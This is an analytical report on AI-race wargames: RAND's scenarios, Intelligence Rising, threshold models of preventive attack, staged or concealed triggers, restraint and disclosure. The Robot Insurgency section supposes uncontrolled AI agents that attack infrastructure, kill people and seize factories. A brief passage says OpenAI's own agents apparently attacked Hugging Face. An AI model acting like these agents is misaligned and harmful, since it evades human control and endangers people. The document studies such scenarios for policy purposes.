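*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about competing AI projects. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because its system has crossed a threshold that the company claims represents AGI. The claim resembles Greg Brockman's about Astra, except that the fictional company wants help from the government.

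Players first had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They then debated what was holding American companies back. Many advocated investing in the companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about how much it would matter if China got AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also more seriously considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

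All the players in a session heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently. In the threshold model's terms, they put different values on p (the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage) and L (the loss if it does). News of the Chinese programme started the argument but didn't settle it. If real officials behave similarly, a trigger may determine when they have to decide, but their choice will depend largely on what they already believe about AGI.

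How players learn of the Chinese programme could also matter. In Girven's brief account of the scenario, China announces it, but in the summary by Predd and colleagues, the players learn of it from American intelligence. An announcement would be common knowledge, while a secret report would reach only a few officials. RAND could compare the two by changing one sentence of the briefing.

### Robot Insurgency

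The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

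RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in the fourth game were officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

In every run, players discussed who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. If it was, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join an international coalition against them. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the attacker in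 the first week could make the right response much harder in the second.

Players also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. Patell and Guest expect uncertainty to have the opposite effect on a state that doubts the danger, whereas these players had just heard about 26 deaths. Prevention in this exercise also covered much more than attacking a foreign laboratory, since players were considering shutting down vulnerable American systems.

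The scenario may have encouraged players to consider force. In RAND's outline of the first turn, the US government is already looking at military options against states that might be involved. Players might have raised these options anyway, but we can't tell from the exercise how many would have done so unprompted.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. A real government could begin with these while it investigated.

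Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In the two runs that considered how to communicate with the public, players disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might need to destroy machines the AI could use, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In all four runs, players wanted international cooperation that included China and saw value in setting up a back channel to Beijing beforehand. The two governments announced an incident channel in September 2026, about a year after Smith and colleagues published these results.

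### Other opening events

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which it reported on in March 2026, deals more directly with preventive action. In it, a Chinese AI for cyber operations outclasses American defences. In six runs, players reportedly favoured acquiring the model or disrupting it, either of which could be far less drastic than an air strike. This would fit the threshold model, in which a covert operation with small downsides is worthwhile at a much lower p than a bombing raid. But the Chinese system already exists when the game begins, so the game cannot show whether players would have acted earlier, while the system was gradually improving.

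*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis that begins when an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Across ten exercises, the 119 participants considered what should count as a threshold for escalation and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Even with rivals seeking such weapons, participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

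A set of European exercises comes closer to gradual change. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. Players had to decide when the pace and scale of the attacks had turned a routine problem into a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance.

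This suggests that people find it harder to act when a problem has no obvious starting point. But the players may also have delayed because the government in the exercise had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. The players also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what the company told them. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, and the government lost much of its leverage over the original developer.

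AI can also feature prominently in a crisis without causing it. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the lawmakers played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, according to Defense One (2026), China effectively quarantines Taiwan, and American analysts suspect Chinese hackers of targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Reporters had to leave the room so that the lawmakers could speak more freely, which means there is little independent evidence of how they reached their decisions.

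### A race that unfolds over several turns

The game Intelligence Rising starts before anyone has built a dangerous system. It usually has four teams, two representing governments such as those of the United States and China and two representing AI companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can also keep their actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together.

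Research follows a "technology tree", a diagram of which advances depend on which others. In the version that most groups played, the tree has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. The highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds such a system must then roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

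Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" of them, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. In one example, China and Tencent learn from published research or espionage that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is pursuing such a system. They launch a cyber operation to halt the project or put themselves in a position to steal the technology.

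Some games ended in military action. The facilitators noticed that China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies and competition had led both to neglect safety. By the end of the period, the facilitators were much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI than at the start. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also highlighted this growing concern.

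Players often tried to negotiate near the end, especially when they portrayed national leaders realistically. These talks usually failed to produce a settlement that satisfied both governments. Even when teams hurriedly drafted an agreement, one of them often broke it, and cyber or military conflict followed in the last minutes of play. The best outcomes came when teams had recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

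The human players behaved less uniformly than the states in Root's model of mutual sabotage, where repeated play makes the competition worse. In Intelligence Rising, players spied and stole throughout, and the facilitators listed the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in all their games. But attacks meant to stop the leader from finishing tended to come late, and some groups reached an agreement instead.

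The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. The published scenario is a single story the project chose to tell, so the theft and retaliation in it don't show how often players stole or retaliated.

### An event or a slow change in position?

In Intelligence Rising, a team could fall behind for several turns without attacking, but it seems to have become more likely to attack once it knew that the leader was close to finishing. The state watching a rival's nuclear program in Bas and Coe's model of proliferation behaves in much the same way.

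However, the game makes this moment much easier to recognise than it would be in reality. Players can see on the technology tree that one level remains, and they know that reaching it could decide the game. Real governments have no agreed diagram of the steps to AGI. If the designers had replaced the levels with a score that rose by a few points each turn, the second-place team might have found it much harder to choose when to attack.

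The approaching end of the game also changes the incentives. Suppose an attack gains a team 10 points immediately but provokes retaliation that takes away 15 over the following turns. The attack would be a mistake in the middle of the game, but on the final turn the team would keep its 10 points because there would be no time for retaliation. Real leaders have to live with what happens afterwards, so some of the conflict in the closing minutes could come from the game ending rather than from anything to do with AI.

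Players sometimes used military force earlier in the game, mostly over Taiwan. They already saw Taiwan as a possible cause of war, and control of the island affected the supply of advanced chips. A growing research gap may be harder to fight over than a familiar territorial dispute, even if the gap matters more to the outcome.

RAND's two-turn exercises can't separate the effects of an event from those of a slow change, because each turn opens with a dramatic development. Their results suggest that the same event can lead to very different decisions, depending on what players believe about AGI and whom they hold responsible for it.

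### How much the results can prove

An exercise that opens with a crisis can't show how likely that crisis was. Researchers who present 50 groups with a cyberattack might learn a lot about how people respond to cyberattacks, but nothing about whether gradual AI progress would cause one. A deadly opening event may also make every group seem more willing to use force than it would be in an ordinary year.

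Even a dramatic opening doesn't always lead to war. In September 1961 Thomas Schelling ran crisis games about Berlin for American officials, and the organisers were struck by how hard it was to get a fight started. Players don't suffer the real consequences of fighting, so they may take risks they would avoid in office. They may also be cautious because colleagues are watching or because they want to show good judgement. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

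The samples are small too. If six groups play a scenario and none attacks, the true proportion of such groups that would attack could still be as high as 39%, using a 95% confidence limit. A review in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, found that most wargames described as analytic had not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for bias or included enough control groups. It acknowledged that wargames have limited resources and that their variables are very hard to control. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, so differences among the four groups might have come from the scenario as well as the players.

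Intelligence Rising has been played far more often, but the evidence comes largely from the facilitators' recollections. Written reports exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on players' actions, compared experiences with one another during the four years, and wrote the paper. Some recurring results were partly built into the rules. For example, the designers had companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early, so governments were, unsurprisingly, usually late.

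The players are unlikely to be typical of the leaders they portray. RAND's Principals Committee exercises put participants in American roles and drew heavily on American officials and analysts. Intelligence Rising was more international, with 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. But at least 39 of its 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences for effective altruists, many of whom worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Players who already believe AI could decide the balance of power may attack on evidence that a sceptical president would ignore.

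Playing a foreign leader is especially hard. The facilitators found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Westerners have much less information when they imagine what China's leaders would choose. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine, such as Red Kraken, avoids some stereotypes that a human player might bring, but doctrine and past operations may not show how China's leaders would react to something new.

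### The facts that players asked for

Games can still provide good evidence about how people reason. Writers in War on the Rocks argue that a game's value lies partly in how and why players reach their decisions, particularly when they have played it only once or twice. They recommend a discussion afterwards so that players can explain their thinking. A group's decision to attack is a single result, but the discussion might reveal several assumptions behind it and several facts that would have changed it.

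In the RAND exercises, players repeatedly wanted information before committing themselves. After the cyberattack they asked who was responsible, whether it was an accident, and whether more attacks would follow. In Two Moonshots they wanted to know whether the claims about AGI were true, whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and how soon. The European officials wanted an assessment of the model from someone other than its developer.

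Most of these questions concern p in the threshold model, or who poses the danger. Players also had doubts about s, the share of the danger their action would remove. In Robot Insurgency, for instance, they doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of infected systems, and did not know which ones to shut down first. A trigger might therefore lead a government to search urgently for information before any attack. A confident but mistaken answer about who was responsible could be more dangerous than no answer.

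Researchers can test how much a fact matters by giving it to some groups and withholding it from others. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the United States might have invested in protecting its infrastructure. If groups that could quickly identify the attacker were much less likely to threaten China, that would be stronger evidence that attribution matters than the requests for it in the original four runs.

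### An experiment on gradual and sudden news

Wargames could also test whether leaders respond differently to gradual and sudden AI progress. Several groups would play the same scenario with only the pace of progress changed, so that researchers could study its effect on their decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels, who calls this type of exercise an "alternative conditions" game.

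For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a group had a cyberweapon against its enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence in their own cyberweapon was a greater danger because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A similar game about AI could vary how players learn of a rival's progress.

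Suppose a rival is building an AI that can break into well-defended networks, and analysts measure its progress by the share of test networks it can enter. Organisers could randomly assign groups to three versions of a five-turn game.

| Version | Turns 1 to 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | The reported share rises from 20% to 35%, 50% and 65% | It reaches 80% |
| Sudden | Players hear 20% in the first turn and get no new figures | It turns out to be 80% |
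| Gradual with an event | The same figures as in the gradual version | It reaches 80%, and the rival publicly claims AGI |

All the groups finish with the same estimate of what the rival's system can do. If they respond only to that capability, the groups should choose sabotage or an attack at about the same rate by the end. If a sudden change attracts more attention or provides a better justification, the second version should produce more attacks than the first. The third version tests whether a dramatic event matters even when it adds little evidence about the system.

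Sarah Kreps's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues suggests a different result, because she thinks much of the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI. To test this fairly, organisers would need a fourth version with gradual progress but unclear reports. For example, analysts might tell players that the share was between 30% and 70%. If groups playing this version attacked more often than groups that received sudden but clear news, that would support her argument.

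Each player should also write down a private estimate of p before the group discusses each report. If the sudden version raised these estimates more than the gradual one, players would be interpreting the same capability differently. If the estimates were similar but more groups attacked after sudden news, the suddenness probably affected how players justified or coordinated their decisions. The estimates could also show that a group that seemed united had followed one persuasive member.

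Several details could easily spoil the comparison. In the sudden version, players may assume that the rival deliberately hid its progress and become more suspicious of it. The briefing would need to give an innocent reason for the missing figures, such as a delay in testing. Players should not know which turn will be the last, because they might then attack when it is too late for anyone to retaliate. Facilitators should follow the same written rules in every version, preferably without knowing what result the researchers expect.

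The organisers would also have to make attention scarce. Players who spend five hours discussing one AI system are much less likely to overlook a small change than a president who reads a short report between meetings on other matters. If every group studies each report carefully, the experiment could miss one of the main ways a real event might matter. Intelligence Rising limits teams to two policy actions a turn partly for this reason. A new game could go further by adding a budget dispute, a hurricane and an unrelated military crisis.

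A convincing experiment would need many more groups than most wargames have. Suppose 20% of groups attack in the gradual version and 50% in the sudden one. Researchers would need about 39 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 12 players per group, these two versions alone would require more than 900 people. If only 35% of groups attacked in the sudden version, researchers would need about 138 groups in each. With six groups in each, even one attack in the gradual version and five in the sudden one would fall just short of significance on the usual two-sided test.

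RAND has already run hundreds of shorter exercises, so an experiment of this size is possible, though finding enough senior officials would be difficult. Students could fill many of the places, and a smaller number of groups could consist of officials, to check whether officials behave differently. Running the same game with Chinese participants would be even more useful, since the American and Chinese governments might respond quite differently to the same news.

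## How actors could stage, hide or defuse a trigger

The organisers of a wargame decide what the players learn, when they learn it and how alarming it sounds. In a real crisis, officials, companies, spies and employees would all have some influence over this, and many would have reasons to exaggerate or hide an event. Three well-documented American cases suggest how this could happen with AI.

### The missile gap

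After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy flights. For years he couldn't cite the photographs in public without admitting that American aircraft were flying illegally over Soviet territory.

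Satellite photographs largely settled the question. A National Intelligence Estimate from September 1961, since declassified, put the number of Soviet launchers for missiles that could reach the United States at only 10 to 25, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour.

Khrushchev's boast spread because it suited people in the United States, and those with the best evidence against it had to keep it secret. Something similar could happen if a Chinese laboratory exaggerated a new model's abilities and American companies repeated the claim to win subsidies. An intelligence agency with a source inside the laboratory might know the claim was false but be unable to say so without endangering the source.

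### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson announced air strikes that night. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution authorising him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. Johnson's officials had drafted a similar resolution in the spring.

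Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study released in 2005 that the second attack never happened. He found that intelligence staff had left out most of the intercepted messages that contradicted the claim of an attack. Johnson had a decision ready and took the first good occasion to carry it out, but he may well have believed the first reports, so this was probably not a simple hoax.

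A government that had already drafted orders against a rival's AI programme could use an unexplained cyberattack in the same way. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, whereas Johnson acted in less than a day.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In September 2002 the American national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". She did not mention that specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely to be for ordinary artillery rockets. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main judgements in the government's pre-war estimate were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence.

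Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years earlier but did not make this clear. The CIA's Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that he might still have them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on Iraq's history of lying to inspectors, who found new reasons for suspicion in each admission about old programmes.

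Ambiguity meant for one audience can frighten another. For instance, China might let rumours of a secret cyber model circulate to discourage American intervention over Taiwan, but the rumours might also persuade Washington that China was about to gain a decisive advantage. This example is speculative, though the mechanism requires only that two audiences hear the same rumour.

### Governments that conceal, bluff or accuse

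A state that leads in AI has a reason to hide a breakthrough, since a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to attack. The leading state could classify the work, keep the model off the market and disguise its research and computing sites. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists concealment and deception among the ordinary ways to protect an AI programme from attack.

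The longer a secret has to be kept, the more likely it is to come out. If the chance of exposure is 5% each month, it is 46% over a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Exposure would also give the rival a specific event to react to and a reason to suspect the worst. There is no public evidence that a government has hidden an AI breakthrough. The closest documented cases are commercial, such as Anthropic's redaction of evidence about its research speedup.

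A state that is behind in AI may bluff about its progress to attract investment and allies, or to make attacking it look more dangerous. It could announce results that outsiders cannot reproduce, or stage a demonstration under conditions it controls. But a successful bluff might provoke the preventive attack it was meant to discourage. No government is known to have bluffed about AGI.

Publicising a rival's capability is safer for a trailing state than faking one of its own. The publicity could win it sympathy from other countries, justify its own programme or build support for limits that would mainly affect the leader. The Chinese defence ministry's *Terminator* warning in March 2026 came while American forces were using AI in Iran. Iran's video revealing the location of Stargate UAE was a more threatening use of publicity. But a government that publishes what its spies have learned risks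 losing those spies, and other countries may dismiss an accusation from an interested party.

Officials can stage a trigger from real intelligence by declassifying the most alarming reports, leaving out the doubts and announcing that a rival has crossed a red line. This is easier when the line is vague, because no one can prove them wrong. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that her agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without one. On 20 June President Trump said she was wrong. Gabbard responded the same day that the press had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could assemble a weapon within weeks or months. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that weekend. Gabbard's statements could both be true, since being able to build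 a weapon is different from deciding to build one. A claim that a rival is "close to AGI" would leave even more room for interpretation.

The closest AI example is the September 2026 advisory on distillation, in which American agencies made serious accusations against six Chinese companies but did not publish most of their evidence. Outside researchers had already questioned the case against one of them, Moonshot. Outside scrutiny, dissent within agencies and questions from legislators all limit what officials can claim, but they work slowly. Congress, for example, published its main findings on Iraq more than a year after the invasion.

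A leader who needs votes has the most reason to stage an event. Johnson, for example, wanted a resolution from Congress. As Patell and Guest note, the Trump administration argued that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran, though some members of Congress disagreed. A president who can order an attack on a data centre without congressional approval has less need for a dramatic public event, and the public may learn of the evidence only after the attack.

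### Companies that exaggerate or withhold

Mueller advises the country leading the AI race not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He doubts that Washington could follow this advice, because companies have a much larger voice than the government and want to attract investment. Chinese intelligence analysts can see the same promises of world-changing power that executives make to shareholders.

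Fraud law puts some limits on false claims about AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that he had claimed AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did so by hand. Prosecutors could check his claims against the company's records. A claim to have built AGI would be much harder to prosecute, because a company can choose a definition that its product meets.

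Companies also withhold models for safety, to protect trade secrets or to avoid regulation, and doing so can attract attention. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because of possible misuse, critics accused it of seeking publicity, and it released the model that November. The case for withholding Claude Mythos Preview was stronger because the UK AI Security Institute tested it independently and found abilities that no earlier model had shown. Without such tests, a foreign government can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution or for publicity.

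### Leaks and planted evidence

Employees may leak because they fear a disaster, oppose a policy or hold a grudge. A few screenshots might be enough to reveal a secret model. But insiders may understand only part of what they have seen, and they risk being prosecuted or losing their careers. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, so more of them may go to officials before reporters.

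A leak can also be about whether an attack would work. Shortly after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, news outlets reported on a leaked preliminary assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The White House rejected the assessment, and the CIA's director said the damage would take years to repair. This was a disagreement about s in the threshold model, the share of the danger that a strike removes. If a similarly pessimistic assessment leaked before a strike on an AI project, it might prevent the strike.

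Third parties might plant evidence to provoke a fight between two larger states or to profit from a fall in share prices. They could forge a laboratory's documents or make a cyberattack look like someone else's. In February 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that one of the clues did not match the rest of the code.

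A forgery can go unexposed for long enough to matter. The United States obtained copies of documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger five months before they were publicly discredited. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the UN Security Council that they were fakes in March 2003, 13 days before the Iraq War began.

AI makes some forgeries easier to produce. In June 2025 an impostor used it to imitate the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to several officials, including three foreign ministers. The attempt failed, and an American official called it unsophisticated. Nobody has publicly documented a forgery meant to start a conflict over AI, so that danger remains speculative. Even unsuccessful forgeries could do some harm by making governments doubt genuine warnings.

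### Promising not to use an advantage

A government that worries about triggering an attack could try to make its AI progress less frightening. Patell and Guest study how the United States might practice what they call restraint, which means convincing its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

They identify two main difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a promise has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger. A penalty that seems large today may then be trivial, and other countries may no longer be able to impose it. The "type shift problem" is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that the current American government is restrained, but thinks a restrained government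 has a 30% chance of turning aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. The rival can then be only 63% confident (0.9 × 0.7) that it would be safe.

The power shift problem affects some kinds of promise more than others. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 units by using its advantage against a rival and has backed its promise with a loss of 30 units.

| Kind of cost | Possible example | Payoff if it attacks | Payoff if it refrains |
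|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: paid only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | 70 | 0 |
| Sunk: paid now, whatever happens | Research on making AI obey limits | 70 | −30 |
| Instalment: paid later, whatever happens | Continuing that research | 70 | −30 |
| Reducible: paid now, recovered if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | 70 | 0 |

In every case it does better by attacking. Raising a sunk or instalment cost would not help, because the government bears that cost whether or not it keeps its promise. An aggressive government would accept the cost to look harmless, since it gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. A cost that depends on whether the government keeps its promise can work if it is above 100. The rival would then be safe without needing to know which kind of government it faced.

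Breaking an ordinary promise would rarely have such serious consequences, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. American diplomats could discuss restraint regularly, which would show whether intentions were changing. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, including covert operations. Each measure would add a little delay, scrutiny or political risk, though none would physically prevent an attack.

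Some of these signals could backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefit would probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That could change if the announcement came during a crisis.

Patell and Guest's most ambitious ideas would make a country lose more by breaking a promise, or prevent some attacks altogether. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. They also propose weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that automatically shuts down important military systems if the United States strikes first. The automatic shutdown would be an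 obvious target for the forgers described above, because convincing fake evidence of an American attack could disable American defences. Patell and Guest consider these ideas speculative and unlikely to win political support today.

Restraint looks more achievable if the rival expects any decisive US advantage to be temporary. The United States might then need to reassure the rival for only a few years, until the rival caught up.

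### Surviving a shock

Resilience relies less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave leaders with more options afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. Cold War planners used "ride out" to mean absorbing a first strike and still being able to retaliate, which made it less urgent to launch missiles at the first warning.

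Resilience also makes staged events less dangerous. A government that expects to survive an attack can spend a week investigating a suspicious intrusion. Resilience also lowers s, the share of the danger that an attack removes, because destroying one site would achieve less. But it is a weak deterrent when an attack costs almost nothing, as Mueller points out in his essay on averting attacks. If the potential loss is 100, a covert operation that costs 0.5 and removes only 2% of the danger is still worthwhile when p, the chance of the danger, is above 0.25.

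A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to prove to rivals that it has no plans for domination. But Mueller thinks most protective measures add little to a state's offensive power, so rivals shouldn't find them very threatening. Private companies may still resist paying for them if they don't think an attack is likely.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would support this promise with better intelligence about each other's programmes, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society against disasters involving AI. Mazarr presents this "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. He thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither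 side being able to escape retaliation, rather than on constant threats to strike first.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Testing discoveries and manufacturing new products would take time, so no country would gain complete dominance in a single day. He worries more about a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control. Attacking a rival's laboratories would do little about most of these. The cyber incidents of 2026 largely fit his account, because they caused alarm without changing the balance of power.

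Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, had already answered an earlier objection from Mazarr and his RAND colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one threatening others. A promise not to attack would be hardest to keep if a rival seemed close to dominance, and Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusions. He also admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. The investments in resilience he proposes would be useful even if the promises failed, which is a good reason to start with them.

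### The disclosure dilemma

Early disclosure might prevent a shock by letting everyone follow progress as it happens. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that rivals would be less likely to miscalculate if they could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Companies would not have to publish their methods. Open hardware audits and records of energy use could provide some evidence without intrusive inspections.

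The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led had grown over six months, but outsiders learned of the whole change at once when the company published its automation figures in September 2026. Monthly reports would have spread out the surprise and given outsiders a record for checking a bluff or an exaggerated leak.

Outside evaluators can make such reports more credible. METR, for example, had access to Anthropic's private data and was willing to contradict the company. A Chinese official might still distrust an American organisation that relied on an American company for access, so evaluators from several countries would be more persuasive. But anyone who can inspect a model closely may also be able to help steal it.

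The argument against disclosure is also strong. Kreps herself notes that a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival stays secretive. Disclosure can also make a weaker state feel exposed. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. His speech reassured Americans and their allies, but it also exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, and some historians think this humiliation contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

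Regular reports and inspections also create dates that governments can use to time a crisis. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had been preparing for months, so the vote did not cause the attack, but it provided a public justification at a convenient time. A government that has already decided to attack can also ignore reassuring findings. In March 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, but the invasion went ahead.

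Dates can be especially dangerous when an agreement attaches automatic consequences to them. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent for automatic penalties. Under the rule, a complaint that Iran was breaking the agreement started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, partly because it would expire in less than two months. A treaty that required a response when an AI model passed a test could create a similar countdown, even if the result was within the test's margin of error.

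Disclosure is probably safest when it starts early, while the figures are still unremarkable, and continues often enough that no single report attracts much attention. Reports that give a range and explain the uncertainty should also be less likely to set off a crisis than a verdict that a company has or has not reached AGI. But once rivals expected a report every month, a missing one would itself draw attention, and they would have to decide whether the evaluators were late or the company had found something it wanted to hide.
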